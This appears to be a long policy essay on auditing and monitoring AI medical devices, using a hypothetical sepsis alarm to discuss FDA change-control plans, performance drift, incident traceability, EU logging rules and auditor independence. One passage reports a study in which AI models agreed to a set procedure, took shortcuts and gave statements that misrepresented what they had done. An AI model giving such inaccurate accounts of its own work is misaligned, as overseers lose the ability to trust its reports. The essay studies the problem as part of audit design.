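Whether the plan protects patients depends largely on how many cases the test includes. If the two versions disagree on 100 of the 2,000 sepsis cases and each is correct on 50 of them, the difference in sensitivity is zero, with a margin of error of about 1 point, and the new version passes. With 200 cases and 10 disagreements, the margin of error would be about 3 points. An equally good version would then fail, and the maker would be tempted to ask for a looser rule.

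A PCCP is very useful to an auditor because the maker writes down the criteria before anyone has seen the results. Small differences can accumulate from version to version, as they can in chains of predicates, so the plan should compare each version with the one the FDA authorised as well as with the previous one. Congress dealt with a related problem when it authorised PCCPs, so a competitor that uses Alarm A as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

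Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that most makers of AI devices do not use a PCCP, which the study's researchers called a "missed opportunity". One difficulty is that a maker has to foresee its changes, but a product built on a general-purpose model can change when the model's developer replaces it. A plan for Alarm A, for example, cannot describe the test results of a model that the developer has not yet trained.

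Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends that device makers negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, also suggested in 2024 that makers rerun a standard test every night to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model. Because the test cases stay the same, even a few different answers would suggest that the model had changed, provided that it normally gives the same answer to the same case. The maker would still have to check whether the new answers were worse.

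### How an audit finding goes out of date

Retraining Alarm A on a hospital's own records makes an earlier audit out of date, as does changing the threshold. Changes outside the product can do as much damage. For example, a hospital's laboratory might start reporting blood lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. A normal-to-borderline value of 2 would become 18, and if nobody adjusted the software, almost every patient would look critically ill. Neither the 510(k) rules nor the PCCP would require a new test, because the maker has changed nothing.

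Patients change too. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues counted the alerts from Epic's alarm at 24 US hospitals as Covid-19 arrived in 2020. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts a day, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched off its alarm that April.

Slower change is harder to detect. Sharon Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build several models that predict kidney injury, then tested them on nine years of later patients. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so an auditor tracking only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have noticed little. But the predicted risks became less accurate, which matters for an alarm that goes off at a fixed level of risk.

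An alarm's measured performance can also fall because the alarm leads to effective treatment. Alarm A catches 80 of the hospital's 100 sepsis cases and gives 90 false alarms. If early treatment stops 20 of those 80 patients from ever meeting the formal definition of sepsis, the records will show 80 cases, of which the alarm caught 60. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, and the share of its alerts recorded as correct falls from 47% to 35%. If the maker retrained the alarm on these records, the 20 prevented cases would count as false alarms, and the alarm would become less likely to flag similar patients.

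### Expiry dates, triggers and monitoring

An expiry date is the simplest protection against relying on outdated findings. Single-audit certificates run for three years and Euro NCAP ratings lapse after a few, but a 510(k) clearance does not expire. An expiry date works even if nobody notices that the product has changed, though the date is partly a guess. If a developer replaces its model every four months, a finding that is valid for a year will describe the current model for only a third of that time.

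An event can instead trigger the new audit. Sensible triggers for Alarm A would include a new model version, a threshold outside the tested range, a new patient group and a sharp change in the number of alerts. The number of alerts is easy to monitor because it requires no diagnoses. Monitoring it would have revealed the jump from 9% to 21% of patients within days, but would miss an alarm that sounded as often as before for the wrong patients. In 2025, the FDA asked for suggestions on triggers as part of a request for comments on monitoring, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

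Continuous monitoring measures performance directly, and how quickly it detects a decline depends on the number of cases. If Alarm A's sensitivity drops from 80% to 70%, a hospital that accepts a 5% risk of a false warning and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop needs about 109 sepsis cases. At 50 cases a month, that takes just over two months, during which the alarm misses about 11 more patients than it would have before the drop. Detecting a drop to 75% would take about 420 cases, or more than eight months. Testing more often increases the chance of a false warning. A hospital that runs a separate test each month, each with a 5% risk, has a 46% chance of at least one false warning in a year.

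Hospitals miss far fewer patients if they pool their results. If a faulty update reaches 100 such hospitals and each monitors only its own alarm, together they will miss about 1,100 additional patients before they are likely to notice. With pooled records, 109 cases accumulate in less than a day, and the hospitals miss about 11 additional patients, plus those the alarm misses while doctors confirm the diagnoses. Hospitals still need local checks, because if the alarm fails at only one of the 100, the pooled figure moves by just a tenth of a point.

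The FDA's existing reports of harm are a poor substitute for monitoring devices in use. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound and the patient dies, the nurse may see no malfunction to report. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), sent in December 2025 in response to the FDA's request for comments, points out that the reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injury and death. It suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients.

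Trade associations answered the same request by arguing that no new system is needed. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the device makers' group AdvaMed wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality systems, and a second group listed existing duties to monitor feedback and handle complaints. The single audit does check those duties. But as Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a design change triggers new verification after release under the FDA's quality rules, whereas an AI product's performance can drift without one. Complaints also depend on someone at the bedside recognising the failure.

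Under Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device after sale. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes closer inspection after sale for AI devices when there are objective reasons to doubt their consistency. This would cost less than monitoring every device, but monitoring could start only after someone had found such reasons.

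### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other open-ended output. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, states that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to carry out its ideas. According to Covington, the main guidance took years to arrive after a similar paper on AI in 2019.

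The paper proposes rating each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, the paper ranks advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain high, although both are only text on a screen. It also ranks autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

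An alarm that displays a sepsis score gives information, one that tells the nurse to start antibiotics directs action, and one that orders the antibiotics itself acts. A mistake could be fatal in all three cases, so the maker would need stronger evidence at each step. The FDA would judge the substance of the output, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors.

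The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence before sale for devices with too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. The approach borrows from the training of doctors, in which medical schools and licensing boards set exams, supervise practice and reassess rather than test a doctor on every possible patient.

The exam would consist of benchmarks in up to ten areas, chosen to suit the device. According to Innolitics, three areas concern safety, such as recognising an emergency and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including calculating doses, and two concern consistency across wordings and groups of patients. The last covers devices that carry out multi-step tasks. A device could also fail by being too cautious, because sending every patient to the emergency department counts as harm.

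The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. In rising order of rigour, it could test the device on old patient records, run it silently in a hospital, test it with trained actors playing patients, have clinicians review real cases, or run a prospective study. Low-risk devices might not need a prospective study. In every case the maker would test the finished product in the configuration it plans to sell, and a good score for the underlying model would not be enough.

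Innolitics expects shared benchmarks to let reviewers compare scores across products. This would be a clear improvement on the 510(k), where each maker brings its own test. Shared benchmarks would also have the usual weaknesses of common tests, and the FDA names leaked questions and unrepresentative cases as problems with public benchmarks. Lenz finds a more basic gap in the paper, which discusses standards for judging performance but not how a maker should set design requirements for a product with such varied outputs. Acceptance criteria are supposed to follow from those requirements.

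Open-ended answers are also expensive to grade. The FDA would consider AI graders if they are independent of the device's maker and the model's developer. It has awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a panel of language models that grades AI-written radiology reports, using 1 million exams (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Even independent graders may miss the product's errors if they learned from much the same data, so doctors would have to grade a sample as well.

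### Less evidence before sale, more after

The paper suggests that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely in use. The maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale covers one version and one group of patients at one moment, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has argued for this since 2024 and sells services to the companies that would benefit. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades before, for questions about effectiveness, but has been reluctant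 to make them in practice. Lenz also notes that the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers.

The trade-off makes sense for failures that are frequent, visible and individually survivable. If a summarising tool omits a detail in one record in 50, its error rate will be clear within weeks, and clinicians can correct most of the omissions. The trade-off makes much less sense for a fatal dosing error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, because the first sign may be a death. An intermediate option is to run the system silently on a hospital's current patients, without clinicians acting on its output.

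According to MedTech Dive, an FDA pilot called TEMPO already exempts participating companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

The discussion paper also invites developers of general-purpose models to file confidential information with the FDA, such as the origin of their training data and their commitments to announce updates. A product maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

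### What the commenters wanted

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, more than 500 comments gave widely differing advice. The two axes had support from both business and telehealth groups, and the arguments were mostly about how to apply them.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar devices differently on the framework's axes. It also warns against sharp boundaries, because if a slightly more directive sentence moves a product into a much stricter category, makers will reword the sentence without changing the risk. The Chamber would use the axes to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not as a new system of device classes. It also objects to the word "competency" and wants tests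 of defined tasks, since a good exam result might suggest a general ability that the product lacks.

The telehealth group ATA Action asked the FDA to compare each device with the care patients would actually get without it (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In much of the rural United States, that may be a wait of several months or no care at all. The principle is right, because a tool that is worse than a good doctor can still save lives where there is none. But it makes approval harder to define, because the same product could help patients in a remote county and harm them in a city where it displaces doctors. The FDA would have to restrict where people use the product or choose one baseline for everyone.

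Groups representing doctors and hospitals argued that makers of generative AI medical devices should be accountable for the devices' safety and performance because makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

### The devices in use and the contract to monitor them

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026. A December blog post, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), puts the number above 1,600.

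The spokesperson said that none of them was a generative AI device. Innolitics counts one, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, and describes it as a conversational language model wrapped around a fixed medical protocol. The disagreement seems to be about labels. If the protocol makes the medical decision and the model only conducts the conversation, it is reasonable to say that the FDA has not yet authorised generative AI to practise medicine. But a hospital that wants to know whether a product might invent a sentence would still want the UpDoc device counted as generative AI.

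On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient-safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the plan two weeks earlier. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is recruiting US hospitals to help build a method for measuring devices over time, but Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. Yesil adds that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish dashboards and evaluation reports, and that recruitment will run until March 2027.

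Public dashboards would show hospitals how competing products perform after sale, which neither the 510(k) summaries nor the single audits do. To compare Alarm A with Alarm B, ECRI would need every hospital to use the same definition of sepsis and to record its thresholds and software versions.

ECRI also collects reports of individual incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. Neither the reports nor the dashboards can switch off a faulty alarm, and Schabacker urged hospitals to decide before buying a device how they will detect a failure and who has the authority to take the device offline.

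## Tracing a failure through suppliers, operators and records

If a patient dies of sepsis that Alarm A never flagged, the hospital needs to know which version of the alarm was running, what data it received, how it processed them, and who decided to run it that way. Traceability after an event is the ability to answer those questions. It differs from the tracing in DO-178C, which links a program's code to its requirements before anyone uses it. Even perfect development records might not show what Alarm A did on the ward.

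### What each party can see and change

A failure is harder to trace when a device relies on another company's general-purpose model than when one company wrote all the software, because the information investigators need is split between companies. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the model can affect when a product refuses to answer and how it formats its output, but the product maker may know little about the model's training, limitations or updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three ways such a product can change: the maker's own updates, the model's continuing evolution, and updates by an outside developer.

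| Party | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, model versions, requests that reach its servers | The model, its built-in safeguards, how long old versions stay available |
| Product maker | Its instructions, filters and test results, plus any logs the hospital shares | The configuration, the range of permitted settings, the choice of model |
| Hospital | Patient records, alerts, local settings, staffing | Data feeds, the threshold within the permitted range, who receives alerts |
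| Clinician | The patient and whatever the alarm displays | The response to an alert and the treatment |

The first row changes if the product maker runs an open-weight model on its own computers. The developer then sees no requests and cannot alter the copy in use.

A developer that hosts the model can also withdraw it. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, report that the Argentine financial company Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A sepsis alarm that stopped working because it lost access to its model would miss patients even if every component had passed its tests.

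### One missed case, two sets of records

Suppose Alarm A works like the San Diego system. At 02:10 it gives a patient a risk score of 0.68, too low to set off the alarm but high enough to send the patient's notes to the language model. No alert follows. At 05:30 a nurse finds the patient confused and calls a doctor, who starts antibiotics at 05:50. The patient dies two days later. The table lists the records investigators need and compares a complete set with what a hospital might ordinarily have.

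| Record | Complete set | Ordinary set |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An update that went live two days earlier | The product's name and "version 4" |
| Configuration | Threshold of 0.75 and instructions unchanged since January | Today's settings |
| Input | The measurements and notes exactly as the alarm received them | The patient's chart, including later additions |
| Output | Score of 0.68; sepsis not among the model's five likeliest explanations | Nothing, because the hospital stores only alerts |
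| Alert shown | None sent and none displayed | No alert on file |
| Human response | Nurse's checks at 02:00 and 05:30, call to the doctor | The same |
| Time | Synchronised clocks | Clocks several minutes apart |

With the complete set of records, investigators can work backwards from the ward. No alert appeared, so the nurse did not ignore one. The hospital's data arrived correctly and its threshold was within the permitted range, so its settings did not cause the miss. The language model wrongly ruled out sepsis. Emails show that the developer had announced the update two weeks ahead, as its contract required, and that the product maker had accepted it without repeating its sepsis test. When investigators run the stored input 20 times through each version of the model, the old one lists sepsis every time and the new one only six times.

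The product maker is therefore to blame for releasing an untested change. The developer gave notice as promised, and would have been much more at fault if it had replaced the model without warning. Investigators still could not say whether earlier antibiotics would have saved this patient.

With the ordinary set of records, the same missed sepsis case has at least four possible explanations. The model may have ruled out sepsis, a laboratory result may have arrived late, someone may have raised the threshold and later restored it, or the alarm may have sent an alert that never reached a screen. Investigators can't rule out fault by the developer, the product maker or the hospital, and each can plausibly blame another.

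Only the nurse's actions are recorded minute by minute, so the inquiry will probably focus on why nobody examined the patient between 02:00 and 05:30. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure.

Each party also controls records that could incriminate it. As one remedy, they could all deposit a daily hash of their logs with an outsider, who would learn nothing about the patients but could later tell whether anyone had altered a log. This does not help with events that nobody logged.

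### Why rerunning the model may not reproduce the event

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same notes can produce different answers. Answers can still vary with this randomness turned off. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from a quiet one, and the tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

Suppose the model misses sepsis in one of every 20 runs on this patient's notes. If investigators rerun it ten times, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that it gets every run right. They would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Reruns without a miss therefore don't prove that the model answered correctly on the night, and only a stored output can establish what it did. Reruns can help investigators judge whether such misses are rare or frequent. The FDA's proposed benchmarks include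 repeated runs, according to Innolitics.

Rerunning a decision also requires the exact model version that was in use, which the developer may have retired. If an investigator asks the current model to explain an old decision, the explanation may come from a different version than the one that made it.

Even the right version of a model can't be relied on to report its own actions accurately. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told AI models to follow a set procedure, such as opening each of 50 files individually, and compared their statements with logs of the tools they used. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and took a shortcut each time. None of the six models tested followed the procedure under the default conditions, though compliance rose to about 75% when the tools that allowed the shortcut were unavailable. On tasks that involved keeping an audit trail,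 the models complied 97% of the time.

Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Shin argues from information theory that no reader could reliably do so. That claim is too strong if the text contains other clues, such as an error the model would make only if it had not opened a file. The models are also old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Even so, the software that runs the model should write the log, rather than the model itself.

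### What the EU's logging rules leave out

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor them in use. A sepsis alarm that needs a notified body's approval as a medical device would normally count as high-risk. The product maker and the operator must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

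The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The maker of a sepsis alarm must decide for itself what to record, and might log every alert but not the assessments that produced no alert, which are the ones that matter after a missed case. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short when a family may have years to sue.

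The logging duties fall on the product maker and the operator, so the developer's records depend largely on what the product maker negotiates. The Act does require the developer and the product maker to agree in writing on information and technical access. Hall Render recommends that contracts also cover audit rights, version control, notice of updates and help after an incident. In the United States, the voluntary file that developers could submit to the FDA might state whether audit logs are available.

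### Flight recorders and investigations without blame

Large aircraft carry two recorders in crash-resistant cases. One stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, many of them several times a second, and the other stores the sound in the cockpit. On Lion Air flight 610, the data recorder logged automatic movements of the stabiliser separately from those the pilots commanded, so investigators could tell what MCAS had done and how the crew had tried to counter it. The records of a sepsis alarm likewise need to separate the model's output from the nurse's response.

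Recorders are useful only if someone preserves the recording. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the latest two hours, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Boeing also could not find any record of the factory work in which someone opened the panel and left out its four bolts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) still concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Investigators can therefore sometimes hold an organisation responsible when they cannot identify the individual.

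Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built may take part, which helps investigators get information from the manufacturer. Someone investigating Alarm A would need similar access to the developer of its model, who might be on another continent.

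Safety investigations avoid assigning blame so that witnesses will speak more candidly, knowing their answers won't be used to punish them. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires possible consequences, and a safety investigation imposes none. Aviation deals with this conflict by keeping safety investigations separate from legal proceedings. US law bars parties from using the NTSB's report in a suit for damages, although they may use its investigators' factual findings. After the 737 MAX crashes, safety investigators explained what had happened while the Justice Department pursued a case against Boeing. Separation only partly resolves the conflict, because witnesses who fear the legal proceedings may still stay silent.

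England has applied no-blame investigation to health care through the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which became independent in 2023. Such investigations lead to accountability only if another body can act on the facts. If a sepsis alarm is outside the FDA's oversight and no family sues, a no-blame investigation may be the only inquiry, in which case the alarm's maker will never have to answer to anyone who can impose a penalty.

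### Incidents that nobody reports

An investigation starts only if somebody reports the event. In the United States, device makers normally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries but need not report malfunctions. In the EU, device makers have 15 days for most serious incidents, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. The AI Act keeps those rules for harm to health from medical devices and adds a duty to report violations of fundamental rights.

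A missed alarm can easily go unreported under all of these rules because it looks like a late diagnosis. The FDA's form also lacks the AI-specific fields that the American Hospital Association wants. Under-reporting in hospitals is much older than AI. In 2012, the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' own incident systems had missed 86% of the events that harmed Medicare patients because staff did not report them.

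Patients could fill some of the gap if they knew that software was involved. According to MedTech Dive, the healthcare AI strategist Dan Noyes, who has a chronic illness, asked the FDA to make sure patients are told how AI contributes to decisions about their care and when the models change. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed out that patients experience a device's failure as extra visits, extra tests and confusion, which official measures rarely capture.

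Incident counts are also a poor way to compare products. US car makers must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. A maker whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of many more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so the better-monitored car can look more dangerous. Regulators could correct for this by requiring every product to record the same data and by publishing how much each is used.

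NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation staff. To encourage reporting, the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The reports reveal hazards that would otherwise stay hidden, but because reporting is voluntary, their number is a poor measure of how often those hazards occur.

### Audits of how the parts fit together

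A system integration audit examines how components, organisations and users work together, to find faulty connections before they harm anyone. For a hospital's sepsis alarm, it could check whether laboratory data reach the model in the right format, how nurses use the alerts, and what happens to the alarm when the developer updates the model. Davis and colleagues trace the practice in aerospace to the 1960s and blame the 737 MAX crashes largely on integration failures.

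A review of AI auditing screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that made integration central. About a third of the 58 concerned health care. Nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. Most lacked an external, independent auditor, only about a quarter discussed explicit involvement by outside suppliers, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the 58 documents set out to assess 33 different qualities, so two such audits would rarely be comparable.

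Audits of general-purpose models usually examined the developer's model or the finished product, and the companies behind them rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other. This is the most important finding for Alarm A because such an audit could miss the failure in the example above, where the model and the risk score each worked as their makers intended but nobody tested the alarm after the update. Some audits also examined only part of what they claimed to audit. For example, one audit of systems for classifying skin cancer measured only the performance of the models inside them.

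In November 2024, Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases, so they will have missed unpublished commercial audits and anything more recent. Their figures describe the research literature better than current industry practice. The lack of access they found is probably common in industry too, since a product maker cannot show an auditor records that its supplier refuses to share.

### Who should answer for a generative AI device

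Hospitals' and doctors' groups want makers held accountable for generative AI devices. The best argument for this is that one maker can test a product once for thousands of hospitals, many of which could not test it at all. The American Hospital Association notes that rural hospitals especially may lack the staff, and that opaque models make flaws hard for any hospital to find. It wants standards requiring vendors to measure performance, investigate when it falls past a set threshold and tell users. MedTech Dive reports that the American College of Surgeons also wants vendors, rather than surgeons, to do the monitoring.

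Product makers can reply that they don't control the ward. A maker cannot see that a hospital has sent its alerts to an unstaffed desk. AdvaMed, the device makers' group, wants the FDA to rely on existing quality rules and warns that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association says that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may need no monitoring after sale. That argument is weak, because alerts from Epic's alarm jumped during the pandemic when the patients changed.

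The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model developers and device makers, wants the FDA to take account of any qualified person who reviews an output before it affects treatment. This is reasonable for a drafted summary that a doctor reads and corrects. But such review doesn't protect against a missed sepsis case, because no alarm sounds and the nurse has nothing to review.

Developers have a different defence. They supply a model for many purposes and do not choose the patients, instructions or threshold. They also have good reason not to collect the patient records needed to check each use. The FDA's discussion paper largely supports them because, as Covington explains, it says the product maker must evaluate the finished device. CTA, a technology trade group, asks the FDA to check first whether existing oversight is enough and to avoid overly restrictive new rules. But only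 the developer can keep old versions of its model available for investigators, and it may be the first to hear of a fault that affects every product built on that model.

The product maker and the model's developer control different things. Calling all of these companies "developers", as the headline of Vaidya's report on the hospitals' campaign does, obscures that difference. A sensible division would make each party responsible for what it can see and change. The hospital would answer for its data feeds and staffing, the product maker for testing the whole alarm, and the model's developer for giving notice of changes and disclosing known faults.

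A patient's family should not have to work out how fault is divided among the product maker, the hospital and the developer before anyone responds to them. The product maker could answer to the family first and then recover its costs from the hospital or the developer if either was at fault. Strict liability would have a similar effect, but the product maker would still need complete records to prove its claim against the others.

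## Who audits, who pays and what a finding leads to

Complete records of Alarm A's failures won't help a patient's family much if the only person who examines them works for the maker and isn't allowed to publish the result. An auditor's independence depends on five things: who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls publication, and who can dismiss the auditor. The table gives the usual answers for four kinds of auditor that might examine Alarm A's maker. Here, an "accredited body" means a private organisation, such as a notified body, that an official authority has approved.

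| | Internal audit | Hired assessor | Accredited body | Government inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The maker | The maker | The maker, from an approved list | The government |
| Who pays | The maker | The maker | The maker | Taxpayers or an industry levy |
| Who sets the scope | The maker | The contract | Mostly law and standards | Law and the inspector |
| Who controls publication | The maker | The contract | The maker and the regulator | The inspector, within secrecy laws |
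| Who can dismiss | The maker | The maker | The maker can switch; the authority can withdraw approval | The government |

Internal auditors fail every part of this test, although they often know the product best. Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA were in much the same position. A hired assessor has a reputation to protect, but the maker can limit the audit to whatever works well and hire someone else next year. Accreditation removes most of the maker's control over the scope, but the maker still chooses and pays the assessor.

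In theory, government inspectors make the best auditors, provided that they have the power to inspect. An institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models may have nothing to examine, even if it is entirely independent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

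### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. When Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron work. Enron had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by assigning them to partnerships. It corrected several years of reported profits in November 2001 and went bankrupt the following month. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

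Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the auditors of public companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and a levy on public companies pays for most of its work. The Act also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner to change every five years. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, so managers can't easily get rid of someone like Bass, though the company still pays for the audit.

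There is reasonably good evidence that inspection improved audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even though those auditors had clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (Journal of Accounting and Economics, 2016) compared them with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Inspectable auditors gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' earnings showed fewer signs of manipulation. The countries may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see why those differences would produce all three results. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reform, and that these had tended to do worse work than those that stayed.

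After two decades of inspections, the board still concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Auditors can also game an inspection, much as a developer can train on leaked test questions. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, which let KPMG improve those files before the inspections. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating by staff on training exams.

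### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. PIP needed a certificate from a notified body to sell the implants in the European Union, and it chose and paid that body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

The certifier TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined its business records or had the implants tested, according to a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. PIP's staff hid evidence of the industrial silicone before the visits. French government inspectors found the silicone in 2010, after surgeons had reported many ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. The Court ruled that the law had not generally required the certifier to make surprise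 visits, read business records or test devices unless it had reason to suspect a problem.

The main failure was therefore one of scope. TÜV Rheinland approved good paperwork for a product that PIP was not making.

The EU has since closed that gap. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. National authorities and the European Commission now assess the notified bodies jointly, though makers still choose and pay them. The number of notified bodies fell from about 80 to about 50, which suggests that the stricter assessment drove out some weak ones. The drop also contributed to queues so long that the EU postponed its deadlines in 2023. Nobody seems to have measured the quality of device audits before and after the reform, as Lamoreaux did for audits of accounts.

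### Does it matter who pays?

Credit rating agencies provide a natural experiment on whether it matters who pays. They used to charge investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that while only Moody's charged these companies, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

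Auditors can favour a client without lying. In a 2002 Harvard Business Review article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described asking 139 professional auditors to judge ambiguous accounts. Those asked to imagine being the company's own auditor were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants that might pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that already had many of the safeguards people now propose for AI. The regulator certified the audit teams and renewed their certificates every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports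 risked losing its certificate. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. People in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees, while a thorough audit cost an estimated 20,000–40,000.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
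2. They paid the auditor from a central pool.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, they tied the auditor's pay to how well its readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, an audit was 29 percentage points more likely than a repeat measurement to show that a pollutant was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points. The same auditors reported more honestly for the plants in the new system than for the plants that hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell, mainly at the plants with the worst water pollution, which were the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, reported that the regulator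 was changing its rules as a result.

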